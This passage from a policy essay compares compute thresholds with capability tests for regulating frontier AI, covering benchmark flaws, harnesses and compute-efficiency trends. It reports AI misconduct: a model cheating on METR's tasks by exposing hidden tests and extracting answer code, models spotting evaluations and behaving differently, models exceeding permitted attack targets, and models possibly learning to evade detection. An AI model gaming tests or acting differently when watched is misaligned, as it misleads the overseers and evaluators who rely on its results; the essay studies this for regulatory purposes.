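But the same scarcity affects the simple rule. The economists who recommended the leverage ratio could test it and choose its cut-off using 37 to 42 failures among the largest banks. Nobody can do the same for training compute, because with no catastrophes on record, the hit rate of a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations can't be calculated. Every model above the threshold so far counts as a false alarm, but that would be true of any threshold.

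A few catastrophes would not settle the question either. If three models caused one and the threshold had flagged all three, its true hit rate could still be as low as 37%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. If it had flagged 42 out of 42, the lower limit would be 93%. The incident collections would also need to record the training compute of the models involved. The details that the OECD says it attaches to each event include the type of harm, its severity and the country, but not training compute.

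The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". Acting before the evidence is in may commit them to measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is a reason to act on weak evidence where mistakes would do little harm. A compute threshold that leads mostly to paperwork, as in the American state laws, is easier to defend on that ground than on its record.

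Some of that paperwork could also make the data less scarce. If the short report New York requires with each new model included the model's training compute and main test results, researchers could later compare the models that caused harm with those that did not.

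## Controlled tests of models: are the causes understood?

The shortage of outcome data would matter less if regulators understood what makes a model dangerous, because they could then base a detailed rule on those causes without waiting for accidents. Most of the evidence about the causes comes from controlled tests, in which researchers give a model tasks under conditions they have chosen.

A rule that uses these tests depends on three inferences: from the test score to a capability, from the capability to what the model will do in use, and from what it does in use to harm. If each stage depends only on the one before it and the relationships are linear, the correlation between score and harm is the product of the three correlations between successive stages. If each of those is 0.8, the product is 0.51, and the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in harm. If one of the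 three drops to 0.3, the score accounts for less than 4%. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody can measure a correlation with catastrophes that haven't happened, but they suggest that a score can predict harm poorly even when all three correlations are fairly high, and can be almost useless when one is low.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

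GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on what it did with these attempts:

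| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, and each is flawed. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it may have cheated because cheating was quicker. Counting cheating as success credits the model with the wrong skill. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years.

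METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. If a law imposed heavier duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the limit by the standard method and above it by the other two. Even the standard method's interval reaches the limit. The measure wasn't very precise before this problem became so severe, either. METR estimated the time horizon of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

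### The harness

A test also needs a harness, the software that passes information between the model and the task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the player has to work out without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

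The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. More reasoning didn't always help in the standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

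Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize regards both scores as valid measures of different things. The score with the standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model performs with the tools its developer designed for it. A regulator worried about misuse mostly needs the second, because a determined user will choose whatever harness works best. But users may build a better harness after the model's release, so a score from before release is only a lower limit on what the model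 can do. And if a high score brings heavier duties, the developer has little reason to look for the best harness.

### Errors in the tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult original mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random subsample suggested that about 1 in 20 had errors. But an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

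SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, had been through a similar process, with three experts checking each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. About 82 (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. One task's tests rejected any solution without a function of a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned. If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure improvement.

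However, models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the release notes of the finished software. Flawed tasks lower the scores and leaked answers raise them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted this advice after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken too. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. Even a model that passed every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high, which is possible because some of them had tests so lax that incomplete solutions could pass. OpenAI uses such results in its safety decisions and warns that flawed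 evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release.

These audits may also lead to better benchmarks, since Epoch AI and OpenAI both used AI models to find errors that human reviewers had missed. But the faulty version of SWE-bench Verified had been in use for well over a year, and a legal limit based on it would have relied on wrong scores for that long.

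### From the test to actual use

Even a benchmark without errors may not show how a model performs outside it. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

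One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, few of which were written for safety decisions. Developers' own dangerous-capability tests may be better, but outsiders often can't check.

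*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) suggests a partial remedy. It treats benchmark scores as noisy measurements of underlying capabilities, which in turn depend on the language model's size. Kearns's statistical model was better than an existing method at predicting scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting. Researchers can therefore estimate capability better by combining many imperfect tests than by relying on any one of them. But Kearns checked his estimates against other benchmarks, so his results don't show whether the estimates predict anything in actual use.

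A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by asking each one short questions about the origin of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest in its family.

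Models may recognize tests partly because the tests are clumsy. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,733 prompts that separated the format of a benchmark question from its context. The best open model then scored only 0.622, and several others did no better than chance. If frontier models also rely on format, evaluators could disguise their tests better. But that assumption is risky, because the experiment covered open models, and the frontier models that Li and colleagues studied were getting better at telling tests from real use.

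Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes what models do is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites September 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In that work, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated, so some of the improvement after training against covert actions may have come from recognising the test. But a study summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

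Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it thinks the situation isn't real. A regulator therefore can't subtract a fixed amount from every good result, because nobody knows the size of the error for a given model, and sometimes not even its direction. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

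### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may eventually help with this. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. They used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt to classify new prompts. In all six open models they examined, this classifier scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

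The models' written output revealed very little of this. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and the written signs was always below 0.19. An evaluator who reads only a model's answers could easily conclude that it hasn't distinguished the test from real use.

Researchers can also change the internal signal and see what happens. In an experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, they trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's expressions of awareness of being tested, the model became more likely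 to misbehave in some test scenarios. The ordinary tests had apparently understated the risk of misbehaviour in those scenarios.

This is real progress in understanding what causes a model's behaviour, because the researchers intervened in the mechanism and observed the effect. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack for closed frontier models. A regulator could use it to question a favourable test result, but not to measure the model's general danger or estimate how many people it might harm.

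### How capability becomes harm

A model's behaviour causes harm only in particular circumstances, and a test of the model alone leaves most of them out. In the biology trial, models that did very well on written questions about laboratory work gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. The intrusions by Anthropic's models required skill, but also a mistake that gave the test machines internet access.

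Investigators can find the cause of a particular accident like this, but there is no theory a regulator could use to work out how much a given capability adds to the risk across all the circumstances in which people might use the model.

Two kinds of test show why this matters for a detailed rule. On ExploitBench, a test of cyber attack skills, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, according to figures from OpenAI that Willison reproduces. On the harder ExploitGym, they scored 42.4% and 30.3%. Astra is more dangerous by this measure but much safer by another. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and Astra never did.

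The first ranking matters more if the danger is a criminal who gives the model orders, and the second if the danger is a model that exceeds its orders. A rule that combined them into one risk score would need a weight for each, and there is no theory or record of harm to calculate those weights from. The 0% result comes from a single evaluation by Astra's developer, built around one known incident, so it can't show that the model would stay within its limits elsewhere.

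Good behaviour in tests could be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to evade detection. This worry is reasonable, and it makes the tests very hard to use in a formula, because a regulator would need other evidence to tell whether fewer detected problems meant a safer model or a more deceptive one.

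### What the tests can forecast

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the models try to attack. Its results showed capability rising months before the 2026 incidents in real systems, so anybody who followed the results had good reason to expect that models would soon be able to break into real networks.

The results were much less informative about what would go wrong. A cyber range measures whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. It could not show that the intruders would be models under evaluation, or which organisations they would break into. A company that wanted to prevent the incidents would have learned more by inspecting its own test machines.

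Tests are also fairly good at ranking models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness and on both exploit benchmarks. An error that affects all models about equally has little effect on their ranking, but it could still put a model on the wrong side of a fixed limit.

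The leverage ratio only ranked banks by fragility, but it was useful because economists could set a cut-off by looking at which banks had failed. Tests can also rank AI models, but they don't provide a cut-off, because nobody knows how capable a model has to be before releasing it would be catastrophic.

A law could get round this with a relative trigger, which would apply the heaviest duties to the few highest-scoring models, whatever their scores. This would protect the law against many errors in the tests. But it would also cover the leading models even if all of them were harmless, and miss a dangerous model if enough others scored higher. The first problem might be acceptable in a law meant only for the frontier, but the second is serious if leading models remain dangerous after better ones appear.

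### Fixed limits and required judgement

The banking argument's condition that causes are poorly understood therefore holds for some detailed rules but not others. The argument is strongest against rules that set a numerical capability limit in law, such as a maximum time horizon or benchmark score. These rules depend on every step between a score and harm, and on details like the harness and how cheating is treated. A legislator could write those details into the law, but the choice would still be partly arbitrary, and developers would have a reason to make their models score well or badly under exactly those conditions.

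A rule that requires testing but leaves the interpretation to evaluators is less vulnerable. METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it considered other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. On that basis, it didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research. This conclusion could be wrong, but it didn't depend on whether 11.3 or 71 was the correct number.

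Relying on judgement has its own problems. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that OpenAI made no problematic changes but could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Expert judgement can also be wrong, as it was when experts overestimated the effect of language models in the biology trial. And a company can dispute an evaluator's opinion in court more easily than a number. A rule based on judgement therefore needs independent evaluators with access and some legal authority.

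A law could still use test scores by letting high scores add duties without letting low scores remove any, much like the floor under the internal model in the simulation of bank loans. Tasks that reject correct solutions, a poor harness and deliberate underperformance all make a model look less capable than it is, so a low score is weak evidence of safety. Leaked answers and tasks that accept incomplete solutions make a model look more capable than it is, but evaluators can check for both. A high score on a carefully checked test that the model hasn't seen is therefore fairly good evidence of capability.

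Some detailed requirements hardly depend on the chain. A regulator can require developers to disclose the harness, report how often the model cheated, give outside evaluators access to its internals, and confirm that test machines have no unintended internet connection. Each requirement addresses a known way in which a test has failed, and the regulator can impose it without knowing how a score translates into harm.

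## Time series: how fast rules of either kind go out of date

Every rule for AI relies on relationships measured before it came into force, and a regime shift makes those measurements unreliable. According to the banking argument, this does more damage to detailed rules, because they contain more estimates that can go out of date. The AI thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations rely on the relationship between training compute and capability. Whether the banking argument holds for AI depends on whether that relationship changes faster or slower than the tests and policies that make up a detailed rule.

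### The same capability for less compute

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth in the size of training runs of four to five times a year over the past decade. Developers have also learned to get more out of each operation, with better algorithms and data. Researchers usually express this gain as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Their central estimates range from about 3 to 60.

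Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a figure near the lower end. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number C for each model, and assumed that C depends on training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed to keep C constant fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

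The estimate of k is based on only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Two generations imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, and the third implies a factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) uses a more direct method. For each of a series of levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any model before them. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach the level. The median fall was 16-fold and the weighted average was 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title.

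The individual slopes ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. Scher explains one way a slope can mislead. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, although nobody had made training ten times more efficient in a week. But removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model only reduced the weighted average to 44 and left the median unchanged.

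| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | Initial training only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI newsletter | All training; the author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | All models catching up with an earlier level, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57×; overall guess 20× | 2–200× |

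The newsletter in the table, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, attributes much of the disagreement to a shortage of data. Companies often don't publish their training compute, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Statistical assumptions also affect the estimates. The 2024 paper assumed all laboratories were equally efficient at any given time, and according to one critic the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

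The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 figure leaves out post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Scher's figure measures the rate of catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is reachable and can learn from the leaders' models. A regulator who wants to know how soon many companies will be able to train a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate. A commenter who had called Scher's method unreliable still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one capability level, but warned that benchmark scores would exaggerate the real progress.

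Efficiency may not improve at a single rate. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments in which a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3×10^16. If efficiency gains grow with scale in this way, developers of small models benefit less than the headline figures suggest. But the experiments were hundreds of millions of times smaller than a frontier training run, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect at that scale.

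### Learning from a larger model

Distillation is the main reason catching up can take so little compute. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one instead of on raw data alone. DistilBERT, an early example, used about 3% of the larger model's training compute and kept 97% of its capabilities.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the compute of the final training run leaves out the compute used by the teacher's developer. Scher included them because existing models will in practice help to train later ones. Scher's choice seems right for a law, since a company could train a distilled model well below the threshold and give its users much the same capability as a model above it. Small developers also have good reason to distil. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which examined models of up to 14 billion parameters, reports that reinforcement learning typically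 gives worse results at that size and costs substantially more.

Distillation still requires a teacher model that already has the capability. If the first model with a new capability needs a very large training run, the threshold will cover that model, and the regulator will get some warning before small copies appear.

### Compute spent at the time of use

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Extra inference compute, meaning compute used when the model is run, improves their answers without further training. The thresholds in the current laws don't count inference compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists extra inference compute as one of several ways a model's risk can change while its training compute stays the same or barely rises. Another is fine-tuning, which typically takes less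 than 1% of the compute used for the initial training.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of a model's performance. Inference compute would be hard to use as a trigger, since users decide how long a model runs, and they do so after its release. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a threshold for inference compute would go out of date like the existing ones, because efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed to run a capable model.

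Scher left out inference compute and argued that it matters little for catastrophic risk, citing a study in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. At that price, needing ten times as much computation per answer would hardly deter a criminal. This argument is plausible for a single exploit but less so for a campaign that keeps thousands of agents running for weeks.

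Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, yet GPT-5 is the more capable model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-4.5 scored 137 in February 2025 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI therefore gained 13 points in under six months with a smaller training run, compared with 11 points in the previous two years with a larger one. A compute threshold set between the two later models would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

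Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting its effort into post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for post-training. The new reasoning methods let them cut initial training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of initial training and the same $2 million of post-training.

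Other models fit the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. At that rate, they would have grown about 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. But the largest models were often not the best, and most state-of-the-art models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

The break may have been partly temporary. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations if OpenAI had continued its pattern of hundredfold growth per generation. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, because post-training compute was growing too fast to stay a small part of the budget for much more than a year. But a law written during the break would still have misclassified the models released during it.

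### Faster progress since 2024

Progress also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on its index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Reasoning models are the likely cause, because according to Epoch AI the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained only 6.

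The evidence that AI progress has sped up is good but not conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong signs of a speed-up in three of four measures. Ho and colleagues also found that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their criterion. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI also warns that its scores from before 2023, which help determine the earlier pace, are very uncertain.

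*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the points on such an index are not units of ability, so a rise from 130 to 140 needn't be the same size as one from 140 to 150. People also design benchmarks with current models in mind, which could make two measures speed up together without a real acceleration. This makes the agreement between Epoch AI and METR weaker evidence of acceleration, but it does much less to explain why GPT-5 scored higher on the same scale than a model trained with more compute.

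Progress may be accelerating further. Globaia reports that METR estimated in a November 5, 2026 assessment that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

### Three years of drift

A steady trend is easier for a legislator to handle than a regime shift, but even a steady trend moves a fixed threshold a long way. If the compute needed for some capability is F₀ today and falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

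F₀ / g^t

Suppose that a capability takes 10^25 operations when a law comes into force:

| Yearly fall (g) | Compute needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3×10^24 | 3.7×10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 1.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^22 | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1 year |
| 16× | 6.3×10^23 | 2.4×10^21 | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7×10^23 | 4.6×10^19 | 7 months |

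The last column shows how long a safety margin lasts. If legislators set the threshold at a tenth of the compute first needed to train a model with a dangerous capability, developers will be able to train such a model under the threshold in about two years at the slowest of these rates and seven months at the fastest.

The rate in the bottom row can't hold for three years. According to Transformer, GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, took about 10^21 operations to train, and the row's three-year figure of 4.6×10^19 is less than a twentieth of that. High catch-up rates probably describe the first months after a new capability appears, when distillation and other easy savings are still available. The top two rows are safer for planning, but even at those rates the threshold is 27 or 216 times too high after three years.

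*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold meant to catch catastrophically dangerous models. Lowering it works only while training such models takes equipment that a government can monitor. If developers could train one on a single consumer graphics chip, no compute threshold would help.

### How many models cross the line

The number of models above the compute threshold keeps growing, even as models with a given capability eventually fall below it. To forecast this number, Kumar and Manning projected that the world's total compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

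| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. An undated count by Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25. That is near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025, but it can't test their forecast, because the count may date from earlier in the year and leaves out models whose existence or size companies haven't disclosed. Epoch AI separately projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first figure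 is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's data, so they could easily share the same mistakes.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell inside their intervals. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from those years. Their database over-represents well-known models, so the true totals are probably higher.

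The totals overstate the growth in regulators' work because they still count old models. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives roughly 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028, about twice as many. A doubling is manageable if the duty requires only a short report, but it would be a bigger problem for a regulator that has to examine each model.

A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger drifts too high each year, so legislators should lower it, whereas one meant to pick out the frontier drifts too low and they should raise it. Unless the law specifies which purpose the threshold serves, the regulator can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

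### A ratio and an absolute number

Both problems affect the leverage ratio less, because it compares two quantities that tend to grow together. If inflation or economic growth doubles both a bank's capital and its assets, the ratio stays the same, and so does the share of its assets that the bank can lose. A 4% cut-off therefore means much the same in 2026 as in 2006, apart from changes in accounting and in the risks that banks take.

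A compute threshold is more like a rule for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. Inflation of 2% a year would take 35 years to halve the real value of that sum, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds a year even at the slowest rate in the drift table. So we can infer little from the leverage ratio's success about how long an absolute number of operations will remain useful as a threshold.

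The 10^25 threshold is an estimate of where danger starts, made with the methods and models of its time. According to the banking argument, simple rules are nearly immune to stale estimates because they contain so few of them. The threshold is only one number, but the whole trigger depends on it.

### Tests and policies also age

Detailed rules would not have avoided the problem. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks whose flaws it later exposed, in August 2024. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, it advised against using the benchmark.

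Saturation makes a test less useful for ranking models, but does less harm to its use as a legal limit. If experts decide that a model that solves 70% of a set of laboratory problems is dangerous, that model is still just as dangerous when every new model scores 95%. Developers may later reach the limit with a hundredth of the compute, but the test will still flag their models. This is the main advantage of a capability test over a compute threshold, and it lasts as long as the test stays secret and valid.

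Benchmarks also become less useful when answers leak or developers train models for the test, but a more basic problem is that a test can leave out abilities its designers didn't have in mind. Scher points out that two years earlier almost nobody was training models to use tools on their own, a skill that recent indices weight heavily. A 2023 rule based on that year's tests might have measured general knowledge very accurately but missed the agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026.

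Company policies change as well, and companies are free to change them in their own favour. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out its safety commitments, with effect from February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition explains this change better than any failure of measurement. The change matters for the American state laws because they hold large developers to frameworks that the developers write themselves.

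In the European Union, the most detailed duties went out of date before they applied. They cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and were due to start in August 2026, with a further group in August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, with their simple threshold of 10^25, had already applied since August 2025. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the high-risk duties cover many more industries. But a delay of 12 to 16 months is a real drawback of detailed rules when the compute needed for a given capability may fall threefold or more in that time.

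### Moving the threshold

One way to adjust a compute threshold automatically is to lower it each year by the estimated gain in efficiency, but the estimates are too uncertain for that to work well. If the law assumed a threefold gain a year and the true gain were tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If the true gain were twofold, it would be more than three times too low.

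A lower threshold would also cover many more models. Kumar and Manning's data already include 54 models above 10^23 operations at the end of 2023 and 19 above 10^24. If a threshold of 10^25 were cut to a third of its level each year, after three years it would fall between those two levels, and most of the models it covered would presumably be harmless.

The threshold can also be defined relative to the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator would identify the largest existing model every few months and cover every new one trained with at least a tenth of its compute. They forecast that this would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year, about as many as a specialised agency could examine closely. Similarly, Epoch AI's database defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released.

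A relative threshold behaves more like a ratio, since growth in everybody's compute cancels out. It solves the problem of numbers, but it no longer corresponds to a fixed level of danger. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 and rises fivefold a year with the largest run, while the compute needed for a capability that initially takes 10^25 falls threefold a year. After three years the threshold is 1.25×10^27, and developers can reach the original capability with 3.7×10^23, about 3,400 times less than the threshold. One very large and inefficient training run would also raise the threshold for everyone else. Epoch AI has observed that the biggest models are often not the best, which suggests that this would happen.

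For these reasons, a relative threshold suits duties meant to find new and unknown dangers, such as close testing by outside experts. Rules for a known danger need a trigger based on the capability itself. Regulators could use a relative compute threshold to decide which models get tested first, and also set a capability limit for models of any size. Because the limit works only if models are tested, developers of smaller models would need to run at least a cheap screening test.

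### Which rule loses more

Drift quickly erodes the advantage that scarce data give a simple rule. In the break-even formula, the number of past cases a detailed rule needs to catch up is inversely proportional to the square of the simple rule's bias. If that bias starts at zero and drift adds the same amount every year, the number is also inversely proportional to the square of the time elapsed. For example, if the bias grows by 0.1 a year and the noise variance is 1, a detailed rule with ten parameters needs 900 past cases to catch up after one year of drift, but only 36 after five.

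This assumes that someone keeps the detailed rule up to date. If nobody does, its estimates become outdated and its advantage may disappear, as we would expect from the banking argument. A compute threshold goes out of date predictably and is easy to change, and in Europe officials can move it without rewriting the rest of the law. A set of tests tracks the danger more closely but needs constant, expensive replacement, because each new benchmark takes experts, secret questions and months of checking.

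Evidence since 2024 suggests that changes in the technology have weakened fixed compute thresholds more than capability tests as ways to recognise a given danger. Reasoning models and distillation made training compute a poorer guide to capability, but a good test would still have detected the new capabilities it covered. AI meets the banking argument's condition about regime shifts, but this does not favour compute thresholds, even though they are a simple rule.

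Duties such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours or letting outside evaluators examine a model go out of date most slowly, because they don't depend on an estimate of how much compute or what score makes a model dangerous. They work the same way for a reasoning model as for GPT-4, provided that the trigger still covers the company that has to comply.

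## Statistics on capabilities: is AI risk too varied for one measure?

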